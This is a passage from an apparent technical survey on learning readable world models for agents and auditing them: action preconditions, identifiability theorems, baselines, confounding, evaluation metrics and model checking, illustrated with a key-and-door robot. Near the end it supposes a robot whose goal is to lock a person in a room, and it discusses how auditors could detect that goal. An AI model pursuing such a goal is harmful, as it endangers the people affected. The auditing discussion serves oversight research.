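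Successes alone can't determine the precondition, because an empty one, under which toggling always works, fits any number of successes. The failures also have to be informative. Suppose that after the two successes, the robot had failed while away from the door and without the key. Either missing condition could explain the failure, so three preconditions would still fit: being at the door, having the key, or both.

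An action's effects are easier to learn than its preconditions. If the lamp was on both before and after the door opened, the data are consistent with a rule that toggling the door also turns the lamp on. A single successful toggle in which the lamp stays off rules this out.

A learner that has to produce one rule must break such ties. DIAS chooses the most restrictive precondition, so it would keep the key. Pasula and colleagues penalize every condition, so with only successes to learn from, their method would drop the key. Aineto and Scala keep both the most and the least restrictive rules. Plans made with the most restrictive rules always work, but those rules may exclude other workable plans. The least restrictive rules allow every workable plan, but also some that will fail. With enough examples, the two sets of rules converge on the true rules. Until then, an auditor can compare them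 to see which conditions are still untested.

Incomplete action labels add another ambiguity. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) gives the example of moving a package between two trucks parked at the same location. If the records don't name the location, a method that looks only at the action's effects can't identify it, because the move doesn't change where the trucks are. The SYNTH method can handle this case.

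### Programs that pass the same tests

A program can express conditions that a STRIPS rule can't, so more programs fit the same records. Both of these conditions for opening the door agree with all four attempts in the table:

```python
robot_at_door and carries_key
robot_at_door == carries_key
```

The second condition is true when the robot is at the door with the key, but also when it is somewhere else without the key. A program that uses it would pass a replay of the records but wrongly predict that the robot can open the door from across the room. A STRIPS precondition can't contain this mistake because it is a list of facts that must all hold. Preferring shorter code doesn't help, since the two conditions are about equally long.

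A fifth attempt, away from the door and without the key, would distinguish the two. But a program can also depend on the history, so that the door stops working after step 10,000, for example. No finite set of trials rules out every alternative of this kind, so people need both data and some preference for simple programs.

Even complete data would leave more than one possible split. For example, the rule that the robot needs a key to toggle the door can be part of the toggling program, or it can be a separate program that leaves the door unchanged whenever the robot has no key. If both versions predict the same thing in every state, data can't be used to choose between them.

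### Turning the axes

The same thing can happen with the variables that a neural network learns. Suppose a point moves on a flat surface. "Right" adds 1 to its horizontal position $x$, and "up" adds 1 to its vertical position $y$. Each step also adds random noise to both coordinates, independently and in equal amounts, from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Instead of $x$ and $y$, a network could store

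$$u = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{y - x}{\sqrt 2},$$

which describe the same positions on axes turned by 45 degrees.

| Action | Change in (x, y) | Change in (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Up | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

With the original axes, each action changes one number, and with the turned axes it changes two. Yet the two versions fit the data equally well. If a function $g$ turns the state $s$ into the latent state $z$, the probability densities are related by

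$$T(s' \mid s, a) = |\det J_g(s')| \; T(z' \mid z, a),$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. The factor in front measures how much $g$ stretches the space. For example, storing a single position at twice its size halves the density, because the same probability spreads over twice the length. A rotation doesn't stretch anything, so the factor is 1 and every recorded transition keeps the same density. This holds for any change of coordinates that preserves volume.

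If the model predicts each number separately, the noise also matters. In the example, $u$ and $v$ still vary independently because the noise is the same in every direction. If the horizontal noise were larger than the vertical noise, $u$ and $v$ would be correlated, and predicting them separately would fit the data less well.

### What ACF's theorem assumes

ACF, which compares each action with doing nothing, comes with a theorem about when this ambiguity disappears. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that each learned variable corresponds to exactly one true variable, apart from relabelling and rescaling, if these conditions hold:

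- **Nothing is hidden.** Every image comes from exactly one state, and both the encoder and the mapping from states to images are smooth and reversible. A key hidden inside a closed gripper would violate this.
- **The states form one connected region.** The proof first matches learned variables to true ones near each state, then uses connectedness to show that the matching is the same everywhere. The room has 200 separate states, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, or other worlds made of separate cells.
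- **Every variable responds to some action.** At least one action must make the variable behave differently from how it behaves under the null action. The room's lamp fails this condition.
- **Training has succeeded.** Each energy function must match the log-probability of its own variable's next value.
- **The solution is sparse.** For each action, at most one learned variable may have an energy that differs from its energy under the null action in a way that depends on the variable's next value.

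The last condition is what excludes the turned axes. Suppose the noise in the example has variance 1, and write $\Delta$ for the change in a variable over one step. The logarithm of ACF's ratio for "right" is then

$$\log r = \Delta x - 0.5 = 0.71\,\Delta u - 0.71\,\Delta v - 0.5.$$

With the original axes, only one variable contributes, so the solution is sparse. With the turned axes, two contribute, which the theorem forbids.

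But the theorem assumes a sparse solution and doesn't show that training will find one. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that the ratio loss leads to one. In this example, a perfectly trained network would get the same loss with either pair of variables, because ACF's ratio, forward and inverse losses depend on the energies only through their sum, and both sides of the equation give the same sum for every transition.

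ACF did recover both coordinates almost perfectly in its own two-dimensional test. Something the theorem doesn't cover may have helped, such as the edges of the grid or the way neural networks train.

### Actions that change several variables

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues note that their theorem can be seen as a special case of results by Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues, who developed DMS. The main theorem in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* allows an action to change several variables, as long as the pattern of dependencies singles out each variable.

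Suppose three dimmer switches control three lamps. Switch A changes lamps 1 and 2, switch B changes lamps 1 and 3, and switch C changes lamps 2 and 3. ACF's theorem doesn't apply, because every switch affects two lamps. The more general theorem can apply, because each pair of switches has exactly one lamp in common, and it is a different lamp for each pair.

The switches' effects also have to vary enough. If switch A always brightened lamps 1 and 2 by the same amount, it would give too little information to separate them into two variables. It has to change the two lamps in different proportions at different settings or in different states.

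The theorem also requires the learned graph to have no more arrows than the true one. Like ACF's sparsity condition, this is an assumption about the learned solution, but DMS's penalty on arrows directly favors solutions that satisfy it. For the moving point, the penalty would select the original axes, which need two arrows from actions to variables instead of four.

The theorem applies even without actions if every variable depends on its own past, no two variables influence each other in both directions, and the dynamics are varied enough. In a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, the robot can bump into the tree and kick the ball, but the ball doesn't move the robot, so the condition on two-way influence holds. Two balls that can push each other would violate it.

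In tests on artificial data with ten hidden variables, most competing methods and DMS without its penalty captured the information in the variables but left them mixed together. With the penalty, DMS learned variables that matched the true ones much better. The penalty usually helped even when the data violated one of the theorem's assumptions, though less.

When the dependencies don't distinguish every variable, the extended theory in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* predicts from the true graph which variables may stay mixed. For example, if one switch always controlled two lamps and nothing else distinguished them, a learned variable could combine the two. An auditor with the true graph would know to read them as one unit, but auditors usually don't have it.

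Both versions assume that variables don't influence each other within a single time step. When a robot lifts a box, the box's contents rise at the same moment, so a model with long time steps could easily break this assumption.

### When actions are varied enough

In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove another theorem, which doesn't require actions to have few effects. They study models that predict the next latent state instead of the next image. Earlier work they cite shows that, under a particular model with normally distributed variables, such training recovers the true variables only up to a rotation or reflection. Their theorem gives conditions under which each learned variable matches one true variable.

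The main condition is that the actions change the dynamics in enough different ways. With $d$ variables, there must be at least $2d + 1$ actions, one of which serves as a reference. For each of $2d$ other actions, Liu and colleagues take the first and second derivatives of every variable's log-probability, which gives $2d$ numbers, and subtract the reference action's values. The resulting $2d$ lists of differences must be linearly independent.

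The moving point shows how demanding this is. With two variables, the theorem needs five actions, and the point could have exactly five: right, left, up, down and nothing. For a normal distribution with mean $f$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the two derivatives are

$$-\frac{s' - f}{\sigma^2} \quad \text{and} \quad -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}.$$

The five actions change $f$ but not $\sigma^2$, so the second derivative is the same for all of them and half the entries in every list are zero. The lists therefore can't be independent, and the condition fails. It has to fail, because the turned axes fit the data equally well.

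An action that also changed the noise would help distinguish the $x$ and $y$ axes from the $u$ and $v$ axes. Suppose "right" raised the variance of $x$ from 1 to 2 and left that of $y$ at 1. After this action, $u$ and $v$ would have a covariance of −0.5, so a model that predicts them separately would fit the data less well than one that predicts $x$ and $y$ separately.

The theorem also assumes that the images reveal the whole state and that training finds the best possible solution. It requires an extra training term that discourages the encoder from discarding information. Liu and colleagues report that simulations confirm the theory and that moderate violations of the conditions do little harm.

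Many robots have plenty of actions because they accept continuous commands, but it is less clear that those commands affect the noise in enough different ways. Even if the theorem applies, it identifies variables, not short modules, and an action could still change every one of those variables.

### The choice of baseline

Even when the variables are known, the split depends on what one compares an action with. Suppose an object moves by $5a + (4, 2)$ in one step, where $a$ is a two-dimensional push and $(4, 2)$ is the drift that occurs even without a push. If the average push in the data is $(1, 0)$, the average motion is $(9, 2)$.

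| Push | Total motion | Action part, compared with doing nothing | Action part, compared with the average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | (−5, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (9, 2) | (5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (4, 7) | (0, 5) | (−5, 5) |

If the null action is the baseline, the world part is $(4, 2)$. If the average push is the baseline, the world part is $(9, 2)$, a push to the right seems to have no effect, and doing nothing seems to move the object left. The total motion is the same either way, so accurate predictions don't show which baseline a network uses. The baseline also affects locality, because a push upward changes one coordinate compared with doing nothing but two compared with the average push.

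The average is a poor baseline because it depends on who collected the data. If another team's average push were $(−1, 0)$, that team's world part would be $(−1, 2)$, even though the object and the drift were the same.

A network can easily end up with this baseline. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, shows what a predictor learns if it sees the history $h$ but not the current action. With $\pi_\mu(a \mid h)$ for how often the agent in the records chose action $a$, and assuming that the records show the true effects of actions, the prediction is the mixture

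$$T_\mu(y \mid h) = \sum_a \pi_\mu(a \mid h)\, T_a(y \mid h),$$

where $T_a(y \mid h)$ is the probability of outcome $y$ after action $a$. If the robot toggled the door on 80% of the occasions when it stood there with the key, and the door always worked, the mixture predicts that a closed door opens 80% of the time. Someone who took this for the natural dynamics would conclude that the door mostly opens by itself. This is the risk with DWM's world head.

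### Models that barely use the action

A network can also receive the action as an input and learn to ignore it. In May 2026, Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, reported a case in which this depended on the training target. Their model has one matrix, $H_0$, for what happens anyway and another, $H_1$, for the action's influence. An action $a$ leads to the dynamics

$$H(a) = H_0 + a H_1.$$

The model was first trained to match the latent state that a second encoder computed from the real future observations. After training, $H_1$ was only about 3% as large as $H_0$, so the model made nearly the same prediction for every action. An action module taken from this model would show almost no effect, even though the actions did have effects in the simulation.

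According to Radha and Goktas, this happens because the real future already contains the action's effect, so the model can match it without using the action input. That can't be the whole explanation, because the predictor isn't given the future. It could do well without the action only if it could infer the action from the history, or if the latent state left out most of what the action changes. The second seems possible because the encoder and the predictor are trained together.

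They then changed the target. At each training step, they chose a new sequence of actions at random, ran the simulator from the same state with those actions, and trained the model to match the result. $H_1$ became about as large as $H_0$, with a ratio of 1.00 ± 0.15 over three training runs.

To check whether the model used the actions, they had it predict the direction of a hidden velocity five steps ahead. Accuracy was 77% with the correct actions, 73% with none and 64% with wrong ones, while always guessing the more common answer gives 53%. The model therefore used the actions, but got most of its accuracy without them. A comparison network of about the same size, trained with the same kind of target, scored 53% in every condition. The new target therefore isn't enough for every model, and it requires a simulator that can restart from a chosen state.

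### Records of choices and results of interventions

So far, the records have at least shown what each action does where the robot tried it. But if something outside the records influences both the choice of action and the result, they may not show even that. Yu proved this in August 2026 with a small example, which we can restate using a door.

A human operator sees a warning light that the robot's camera doesn't show. The light is on half the time, and the operator presses a button exactly when it is on. In the records, the door opens after every press and never opens otherwise. This is compatible with two different worlds:

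- The button opens the door, and the light has no effect.
- The light's circuit opens the door, and the button does nothing.

The two worlds produce identical records, so a larger network or more recordings of the same operator wouldn't help distinguish them. Their records would differ only if somebody pressed the button regardless of the light. The door would then always open in the first world, but only half the time in the second. In Yu's notation, the records give $p(Y \mid H, A)$, the probability of outcome $Y$ given history $H$ and action $A$. An action module should describe $P(Y \mid H, \text{do}(A))$, the probability when someone sets the action from outside.

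ACF would credit the button with opening the door in both worlds. It corrects for how often the agent chose each action, but it estimates that frequency from the latent state, which doesn't include the light.

The two probabilities are equal if nothing outside the recorded history influences both the choice of action and the result, and if every action of interest has some chance of occurring in every situation of interest. Expert demonstrations often fail the second requirement because experts rarely do things they expect to go wrong.

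Yu also calculates how much a single trial can reduce an agent's loss. Suppose the familiar action always earns 0.5 points, while an untried action earns 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. An agent that imitates the records always takes the familiar action and may miss out on 0.5 points. Without further information, an agent's best strategy is to choose between the actions at random, which limits the expected loss to 0.25 in either world. Trying the new action once reveals which world the agent is in and reduces the loss to zero.

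### Experiments that would settle the split

Each ambiguity calls for a different experiment:

| What the records leave open | What to try |
|---|---|
| Whether the key is a precondition | Toggle the door without the key, with everything else as in a successful attempt |
| Which of several programs is right | Run them all on many states, then test the real system where their predictions differ |
| Which latent variables are the true ones | Add actions that affect different combinations of variables, or that change the noise in only some of them |
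| What happens without the agent | Record the null action from the same states as the other actions |
| Whether the model has learned to use the action | Restart from one state with different actions, and compare the predicted differences with the real ones |
| Whether a hidden cause explains the result | Choose actions at random |

A simulator that can save and restore its state makes it easy to run every action and the null action from the same starting point. These runs provide the baseline and a test of whether the model uses its action input. Because the experimenter sets the action, a hidden cause can't influence the choice.

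On a real robot, some of these trials are slow or dangerous, and a single trial may be inconclusive because its result could be due to chance. If the button does nothing and the light comes on at random half the time, there is still a 1/32 probability that the door opens after each of five forced presses in a row.

For the moving point, more trials with the same five actions would never help people choose between the original and the turned axes, because both give the same predictions for all five actions. If nobody can add an action for which the predictions differ, people have to choose on other grounds, such as a preference for modules that change only one number.

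## Whether the modules predict consequences correctly

A person can read the module for "toggle door", and the module can be faithful to its network, but its predictions about the door may still be wrong. To check them, an auditor compares them with what happens, either in records or in new trials. This comparison can establish more about some kinds of mistakes than others.

### Four kinds of mistake

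| Mistake | Example in the room | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong effect | Opening the door also moves the robot through it | Any successful toggle |
| Wrong precondition | The door rule leaves out the key | Trying the door without the key |
| Missing module | The model has no law for the lamp | Watching the lamp, even while the robot does nothing |
| Error from chaining | The move rules ignore a wheel that slips once in 100 moves | Comparing predictions many steps ahead |

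Errors in a module's predicted effects are the easiest to catch, because every successful use of the action tests them. A wrong precondition can make the model predict effects that don't occur or miss effects that do, and it can go unnoticed however many times the action succeeds.

Reading the existing modules can't reveal that one is missing. For example, if no module describes how a lamp changes, a STRIPS-like model predicts that the lamp never changes. The records will show this error as soon as the lamp turns on or off, but only if the state includes the lamp.

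Chaining modules together can produce large errors even when each module seems accurate by itself. If each step is correct 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that a 50-step prediction is entirely correct is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%. Raising this to 95% would require about 99.9% accuracy per step.

In practice, a model's errors are rarely independent. If a model is wrong only about one corner of a room, it may predict every step correctly for a plan that avoids the corner, while a plan that crosses it repeatedly may fail every time. Planners can make this worse because they choose the plan with the best predicted result, and a plan sometimes looks best because the model is wrong about it.

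### Measuring the predicted effect of an action

A model can have low prediction error and still be wrong about how changing an action changes the outcome. Suppose one push moves a block 5 cm and a slightly harder push moves it 7 cm. One model predicts 10 and 12 cm, and another predicts 6 cm for both. The second model has the smaller error, but it predicts that pushing harder makes no difference. The first correctly predicts that the harder push moves the block 2 cm farther.

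Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a measure that separates the two models. They call it the action-perturbation (AP) metric:

$$AP = \frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true change in the outcome when the action changes, and $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change. The first model scores |2 − 2| / 2 = 0 and the second |0 − 2| / 2 = 1. A score above 1 is worse than ignoring the change of action altogether.

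To find $\Delta$, Gaggar and colleagues run a simulator twice from the same state. The second run alters only the first action, and both runs then continue with the same later actions. When averaging, they give each case a weight proportional to the size of its true change, so the total is

$$AP = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat\Delta_i - \Delta_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert}.$$

They used the metric to test how training data affect a model. They retrained only the part of TD-MPC2, an undivided model, that predicts the next latent state. Each time, the 100,000 training interactions came from an expert, from an expert with random noise added to each action, or from an even sweep of the workspace. In one task a robot arm pushes a cube to a goal, and in the other it inserts a peg into a box. The table shows prediction errors five steps ahead.

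| Training data | Push, state error | Push, AP | Peg, state error | Peg, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Expert with noise | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Even sweep | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |

On the peg task, the model trained on expert data did worse than it would have by ignoring the altered action. One step ahead, state error did not distinguish it from the model trained with noise (0.025 for both), but its AP score was 0.89, compared with 0.65 for the model trained with noise.

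The even sweep covered the workspace most uniformly and gave the worst results here, probably because it spread 100,000 interactions too thinly. Noise didn't always help either. On the push task, the model trained with noise scored 1.31 when predicting one step ahead, compared with 0.76 for the model trained on expert data alone. All three models scored above 1 when predicting ten steps ahead on the peg task.

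Part of each score is error from the linear formula that translates latent states into positions. Even with latent states encoded from the true future images, the score five steps ahead would be 0.37 on the push task and 0.19 on the peg task.

An auditor could grade each action module by computing the score for that action alone. But a module with a good average score could still have a wrong precondition. Gaggar and colleagues altered actions along 50 runs of a trained agent. If such an agent always brought the key, none of the cases would test trying to open the door without it. The method also requires a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state, and it isn't yet known how closely the score is related to success at planning.

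### Branching from a saved game

Readable modules can be tested in a similar way, and their failures are more informative. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for Atari-style games that keeps a list of "mechanisms". Each mechanism specifies its trigger conditions, the actions it applies to, and the predicted changes in objects, rewards and lives, so it is close to an action module. A language model proposes edits to the list, and the system tests them before accepting or rejecting them.

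One test replays recorded transitions. A stricter test saves the game at some point, then runs a short sequence of actions from there in both the real game and the mechanisms. The sequence is often a recorded one with one or a few actions replaced. Shindo and colleagues prefer the stricter test because a model can be made to fit a record after the fact.

| Game | Recorded transitions | New branches | New branches, decision-tree model |
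|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Seaquest | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| King Kong | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The scores count only things that should have changed, so a model that always predicts no change gets 0. The mechanisms did much better than a decision tree trained on the same amount of data, but in every game they scored lower on new branches than on recorded transitions. In King Kong they missed most of the changes on new branches, yet the agent still got a higher game score than the other methods in the comparison. This suggests that a high game score is weak evidence that an agent's modules predict correctly.

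When a branch goes wrong, the mechanisms help identify the type of mistake. If a mechanism predicted an event that didn't happen, its trigger is probably too broad. If the event happened but the object moved the wrong distance, the mechanism's effect is wrong. A change that no mechanism predicted may mean that a mechanism is missing. The system uses these mismatches to propose repairs.

The test works only if the game can be saved and restored and software can extract the objects from each frame. It also misses any kind of object that the model has no term for.

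### Actions that nobody has tried

Even with a simulator, somebody has to decide which actions to try. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, show why past behavior is a poor guide. Their proof uses a small decision problem, which we can restate with three buttons:

- The first button never pays.
- The second pays with an unknown probability.
- The third always pays.

The agent's world model predicts that none of them gives a reward, and its planner considers only the first two. Since the model predicts the same outcome for both, the agent always presses the first and gets no reward.

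The failure could come from either the planner or the model. If the second button never gives a reward, the planner failed by overlooking the third, and a perfect model wouldn't have helped. If the second button always gives a reward, the model caused the failure. The records are the same in both cases, however long the agent continues, and the model's predictions about the button the agent presses are exactly right.

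Zhu and colleagues made 400 pairs of small worlds. Both worlds in a pair had the same past record and the same learned model, but one untried action had a different effect in each. From the record alone, the source of the loss could be identified in 50.25% of cases, no better than chance. With enough targeted trials of the untried action, accuracy rose to 100%. The average error in the estimated effect of the model's mistake fell from 0.090 to 0.019.

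The number of trials needed depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an untried action succeeds more or less than half the time, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong either way. Zhu and colleagues' lower bound implies that distinguishing a 60% success rate from 40% takes at least 17 trials. Halving the difference roughly quadruples that minimum, so distinguishing 55% from 45% takes at least 67 trials, and distinguishing 51% from 49% takes at least 1,657.

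This suggests testing the predictions that affect a decision instead of certifying the whole model. A tiny error can reverse the choice between two nearly equal actions, but a robot that only needs the door may still choose correctly despite a large error about the lamp. Zhu and colleagues' method accepts a proposed action only if its predicted advantage is larger than a bound on the relevant error. In 11,520 test decisions, accepting every action with a positive predicted advantage did harm in 5.10% of cases, and the stricter rule cut this to 0.30%. However, the stricter rule may also reject good proposals, and with little evidence it can reject all of them.

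The worlds in these experiments had only 16 states and four actions. Zhu and colleagues also tried the idea on language-model agents that call software tools, but they don't claim the same guarantee there. One agent, Llama-3.1-8B, completed 69% of the tasks in a function-calling test by itself, 23% when it adopted every revision that a learned world model suggested, and 78% when it adopted revisions selectively. On two other tests, adopting every revision helped this agent slightly, so the same world model can help with some requests and hurt with others.

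### Checking learned rules against the true ones

The builders of an artificial environment know its true rules, so an auditor can check the learned rules against them directly. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, using World of Workflows, a test environment based on office software. Its actions have side effects that the software doesn't report. A language model guesses these hidden rules from earlier runs, tests each guess in a fresh copy of the environment, and keeps those that the evidence supports.

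In one run, an agent registered six pieces of equipment, including a server worth $10,500. The evaluator reported that the server's stored cost was $12,575, then stopped checking because it had found an error. Because it reported no errors for the other five items, which were all worth less than $10,000, the language model guessed that the software increases only costs over $10,000.

The guess had a roughly correct effect but a wrong precondition, and new trials exposed it. An item entered at $9,000 was stored at $10,850, and one entered at $10,000 was stored at $12,000. All the results fit one formula:

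$$\text{stored cost} = 1.15 \times \text{entered cost} + 500.$$

Further trials confirmed this for other equipment and for costs from $5,000 to $20,000. They also showed that the software does not change a cost if someone corrects it later. Without the trials, the agent's rule would have been readable but wrong for every cheaper item.

Gao and colleagues then compared all the rules that four language models had kept with the environment's true workflows.

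| Language model | Rules kept | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 49 | 5 | 0 |

A partly correct rule describes the right mechanism but applies it too narrowly or too broadly. One rule covered only draft articles when it should have covered others too, and another left out an exception for reassigning managers. The remaining mistakes were therefore all about when a rule applies, and these are the hardest to find in records of successful actions.

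Finding no wrong rules among 54 is encouraging, but the sample is small. The true error rate could still be as high as about 5% even if the rules were independent, and they aren't, because the four models learned from the same 20 training tasks and often found the same workflows.

The count also omits workflows that a model never discovered, because Gao and colleagues started from each rule the model had kept and looked for the matching workflow. A model that kept one correct rule and missed everything else would get a perfect result. Measuring completeness would require counting how many of the true workflows each model had covered.

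In a real company, nobody would have a complete list, and the auditor would depend on trials like those for the equipment costs. These trials seem worth the effort. The four models ran 64 checks, of which 50 supported the original guess, 8 led to a revised rule and 6 were inconclusive. When GLM-5.3-Flash kept its guesses without checking them, the share of test tasks completed without breaking a policy fell from 75% to 65%. That difference is only two tasks out of 20, however, and Gao and colleagues ran each version only once.

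### What a proof about the model covers

A readable model allows proofs about every case it contains, whereas trials test one case at a time. A program called a model checker goes through the states the model can reach and checks whether a stated requirement always holds. For the room, it could check all 1,400 combinations of action and state to prove that the door never changes unless the robot toggles it with the key in hand. It can also calculate exact probabilities. If the lamp is off at the start, the chance that it comes on at least once in five steps is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%.

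In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes building such checks into learning. A language model would write a world model in PRISM, a language for describing systems with chance events. A model checker such as Storm would then test the world model against a requirement like "deliver the package and never collide with anyone". If the world model fails the requirement, the checker can return a counterexample, which the language model would use to revise it. This is a research agenda, and Delgrange reports no experiments.

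The proof applies only to the program, which may be wrong about the world. If the door rule leaves out the key, the checker will prove that a robot without a key can leave the room. Delgrange describes a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. Checking this model would produce a proof that the shortcut is safe.

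To transfer a proof to the world, one needs a limit on the model's error. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. A probability that the checker calculates for $H$ steps can then be off by at most

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^H.$$

An error of 1% per step can grow to 39% after 50 steps. A proof that the robot collides with probability at most 0.1% in the model would then guarantee only that the real probability is below 40%. If the error per step were 0.01%, the upper limit would be about 0.6%, which might be useful.

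Predictions of total reward can be off by more, because an early mistake can affect every later step. If each step earns between 0 and 1 points and the model has the rewards right, Zhu and colleagues' limit on the error in the total is $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$. For 50 steps ($H = 50$) and a 1% error ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), that is 12.25 points out of 50. Actual errors can come close to this limit. In one of their examples, the model wrongly includes a small chance of getting stuck at each step, and with the same numbers its prediction would be off by 10.5 points.

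The limit $\varepsilon$ also has to hold everywhere the plan might go, so a low average error on the training records isn't enough. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the number of trials needed to certify a whole transition function with 95% confidence. For the room, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would take about 7,500 trials of each of the 1,400 combinations, or 10.5 million in total. Guaranteeing at most 1% would take a hundred times as many.

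Small modules could reduce the number of trials needed. If the auditor may assume that the door depends only on the action, the robot's cell, the key and the door itself, there are 700 combinations with two outcomes each. By the same formula, certifying the door takes about 620 trials per combination, or 430,000 in total. But if that assumption is false, for example because the lamp's circuit also affects the lock, an auditor who ignores the lamp could certify a rule that is wrong whenever the lamp is on.

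Another option is to limit what the proof covers. Delgrange suggests marking rarely visited areas as uncertified, so the robot would not use the shortcut until it had gathered more data there. A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new plan only if it improves on the old one under all of them. It would reject a plan to leave the room without the key until somebody had tried the door without it.

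## What the modules reveal about the agent

Two robots could share every rule of the key-and-door room while one aims to leave and the other aims to lock the door so that nobody without the key can get out. If both stood at the door holding the key, both would predict that toggling opens a closed door and closes an open one.

| Robot | If the door is closed | If the door is open |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to leave | toggles it | walks out |
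| Wants to lock the door | does nothing | toggles it |

The robots behave differently in both cases, although their action modules are identical. Behavior depends on how an agent ranks outcomes, which is what "wants" means here, and also on how it chooses actions. If the robot that wants to leave considers only one action ahead, it will never fetch a key from across the room, because no single move opens the door. An observer could easily conclude that it doesn't want to leave.

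*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent's world model, goal and policy are related. Planning uses a world model and a goal to produce a policy for choosing actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. The paper's own method recovers the world model from a policy and known goals. Someone who reads the action modules has only the world model, so they would still need the policy to infer the goal, or the goal to work out the policy.

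Watching the robot as well may not be enough to identify its goal. A robot that closes the door might be locking someone in or keeping out a draft. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a goal only from behavior in several environments. For example, one could check whether the robot still closes the door when the room is empty.

### Which audit questions the modules answer

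Suppose a person without a key is in the room, and the robot is about to close the door from outside.

| Question | Where an auditor can look |
|---|---|
| Does the robot predict that toggling will shut the person in? | The rule for toggling, and whatever the model records about the person |
| Is the prediction correct? | Trials in the real room |
| Would the robot toggle the door anyway? | Its goal and its way of choosing, or tests of its behavior |
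| Does it toggle the door because this shuts the person in? | Whether its choice changes when the prediction changes |

Answering the first question from the modules requires the model to have a variable for the person. A model that tracks only the robot, the key, the door and the lamp predicts that the door will be closed, but not that a person will be shut in. Somebody also has to specify that shutting a person in counts as harm.

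Readable modules can also help an auditor test whether the robot's choice to close the door depended on the person being shut in. The auditor could edit the model so that it predicts the person can always get out, then run the robot's planner again. If the robot now leaves the door open, its original choice depended on the person being shut in. This test works only if the robot uses the modules to choose its actions.

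### Planning through a model and training inside one

If an agent plans through its model, someone who has the model, the rule for scoring predicted results and the search procedure can work out its choice in advance. The modules alone are not enough, because they don't include the scoring rule. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for leaving a room and 1 more for closing the door behind it, and its model predicts that closing the door will shut a person in. The robot closes the door if there is no penalty for shutting the person in, and leaves it open if the penalty is 100 points.

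Other agents train inside a world model, which replaces the real environment while a separate policy network learns by trial and error. The policy can then act without the model. If the model's door rule leaves out the key, the policy will probably learn to go straight to the door, and a person who reads the rule could predict this. However, correcting the rule afterwards does not change the policy until somebody retrains it, so the auditor's editing test would show no change in the policy's choices, whatever the policy's goal.

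### Tracing a policy's failure to the model's errors

A policy trained inside a world model often does worse in the real environment, but many of the model's errors may not contribute to this drop in performance. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) presents a way to find the errors that do contribute.

The method starts with a real run that went badly. At any time step, it can keep what happened or substitute the model's prediction, then let the policy continue. Comparing the scores of many such mixed runs shows how much each step contributed to the bad result. These contributions are measured as Shapley values, a concept from game theory that averages the difference a step makes across all combinations of the other steps.

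For example, suppose a robot trained in a model where the lamp never changes and the door never sticks. It earns 10 points if it leaves the room in time. In the real run, the lamp comes on at step 4, the door sticks at step 12, and the robot is too late. Replacing what happened at step 4 with the model's prediction leaves the score at 0, while doing the same at step 12 raises it to 10, so step 12 gets all the blame. If a wheel had also slipped at step 7, and either delay alone would have made the robot late, only replacing both steps would raise the score to 10. Steps 7 and 12 would then get 5 points of blame each.

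Even a 20-step run has over a million combinations of steps. Li and colleagues therefore divide the run in half, discard any half that gets no blame, and keep dividing what is left.

In one test, a Pong agent that normally wins by 21 points won by only 15 when the screen sometimes went black. The method found the two blackouts responsible, the first of which came at step 536 but didn't show its effect on the score until about step 600. On runs of up to 3,000 steps, the method needed at most 156 simulated runs, while a version without the repeated halving needed 750 on average for only 100 steps. In a simple grid world, the method also found up to five planted penalties in a run of a million steps.

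All of these tests used an ordinary simulator as the "world model" and an altered copy as the "real world", so it isn't yet clear how well the method works with learned models. The method also assumes that few errors matter and that they all change the score in the same direction. If one error helps the agent and another hurts it, their effects can cancel out, and the method may discard the half that contains them both.

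In a model made of modules, the step found to be at fault would also show which module to repair, which in the robot's case is the rule for the door. But the method explains only the difference between the scores in the model and in the real environment. A policy trained to lock people in would do so in both, so there would be no difference to explain.

### Recovering a world model from behavior

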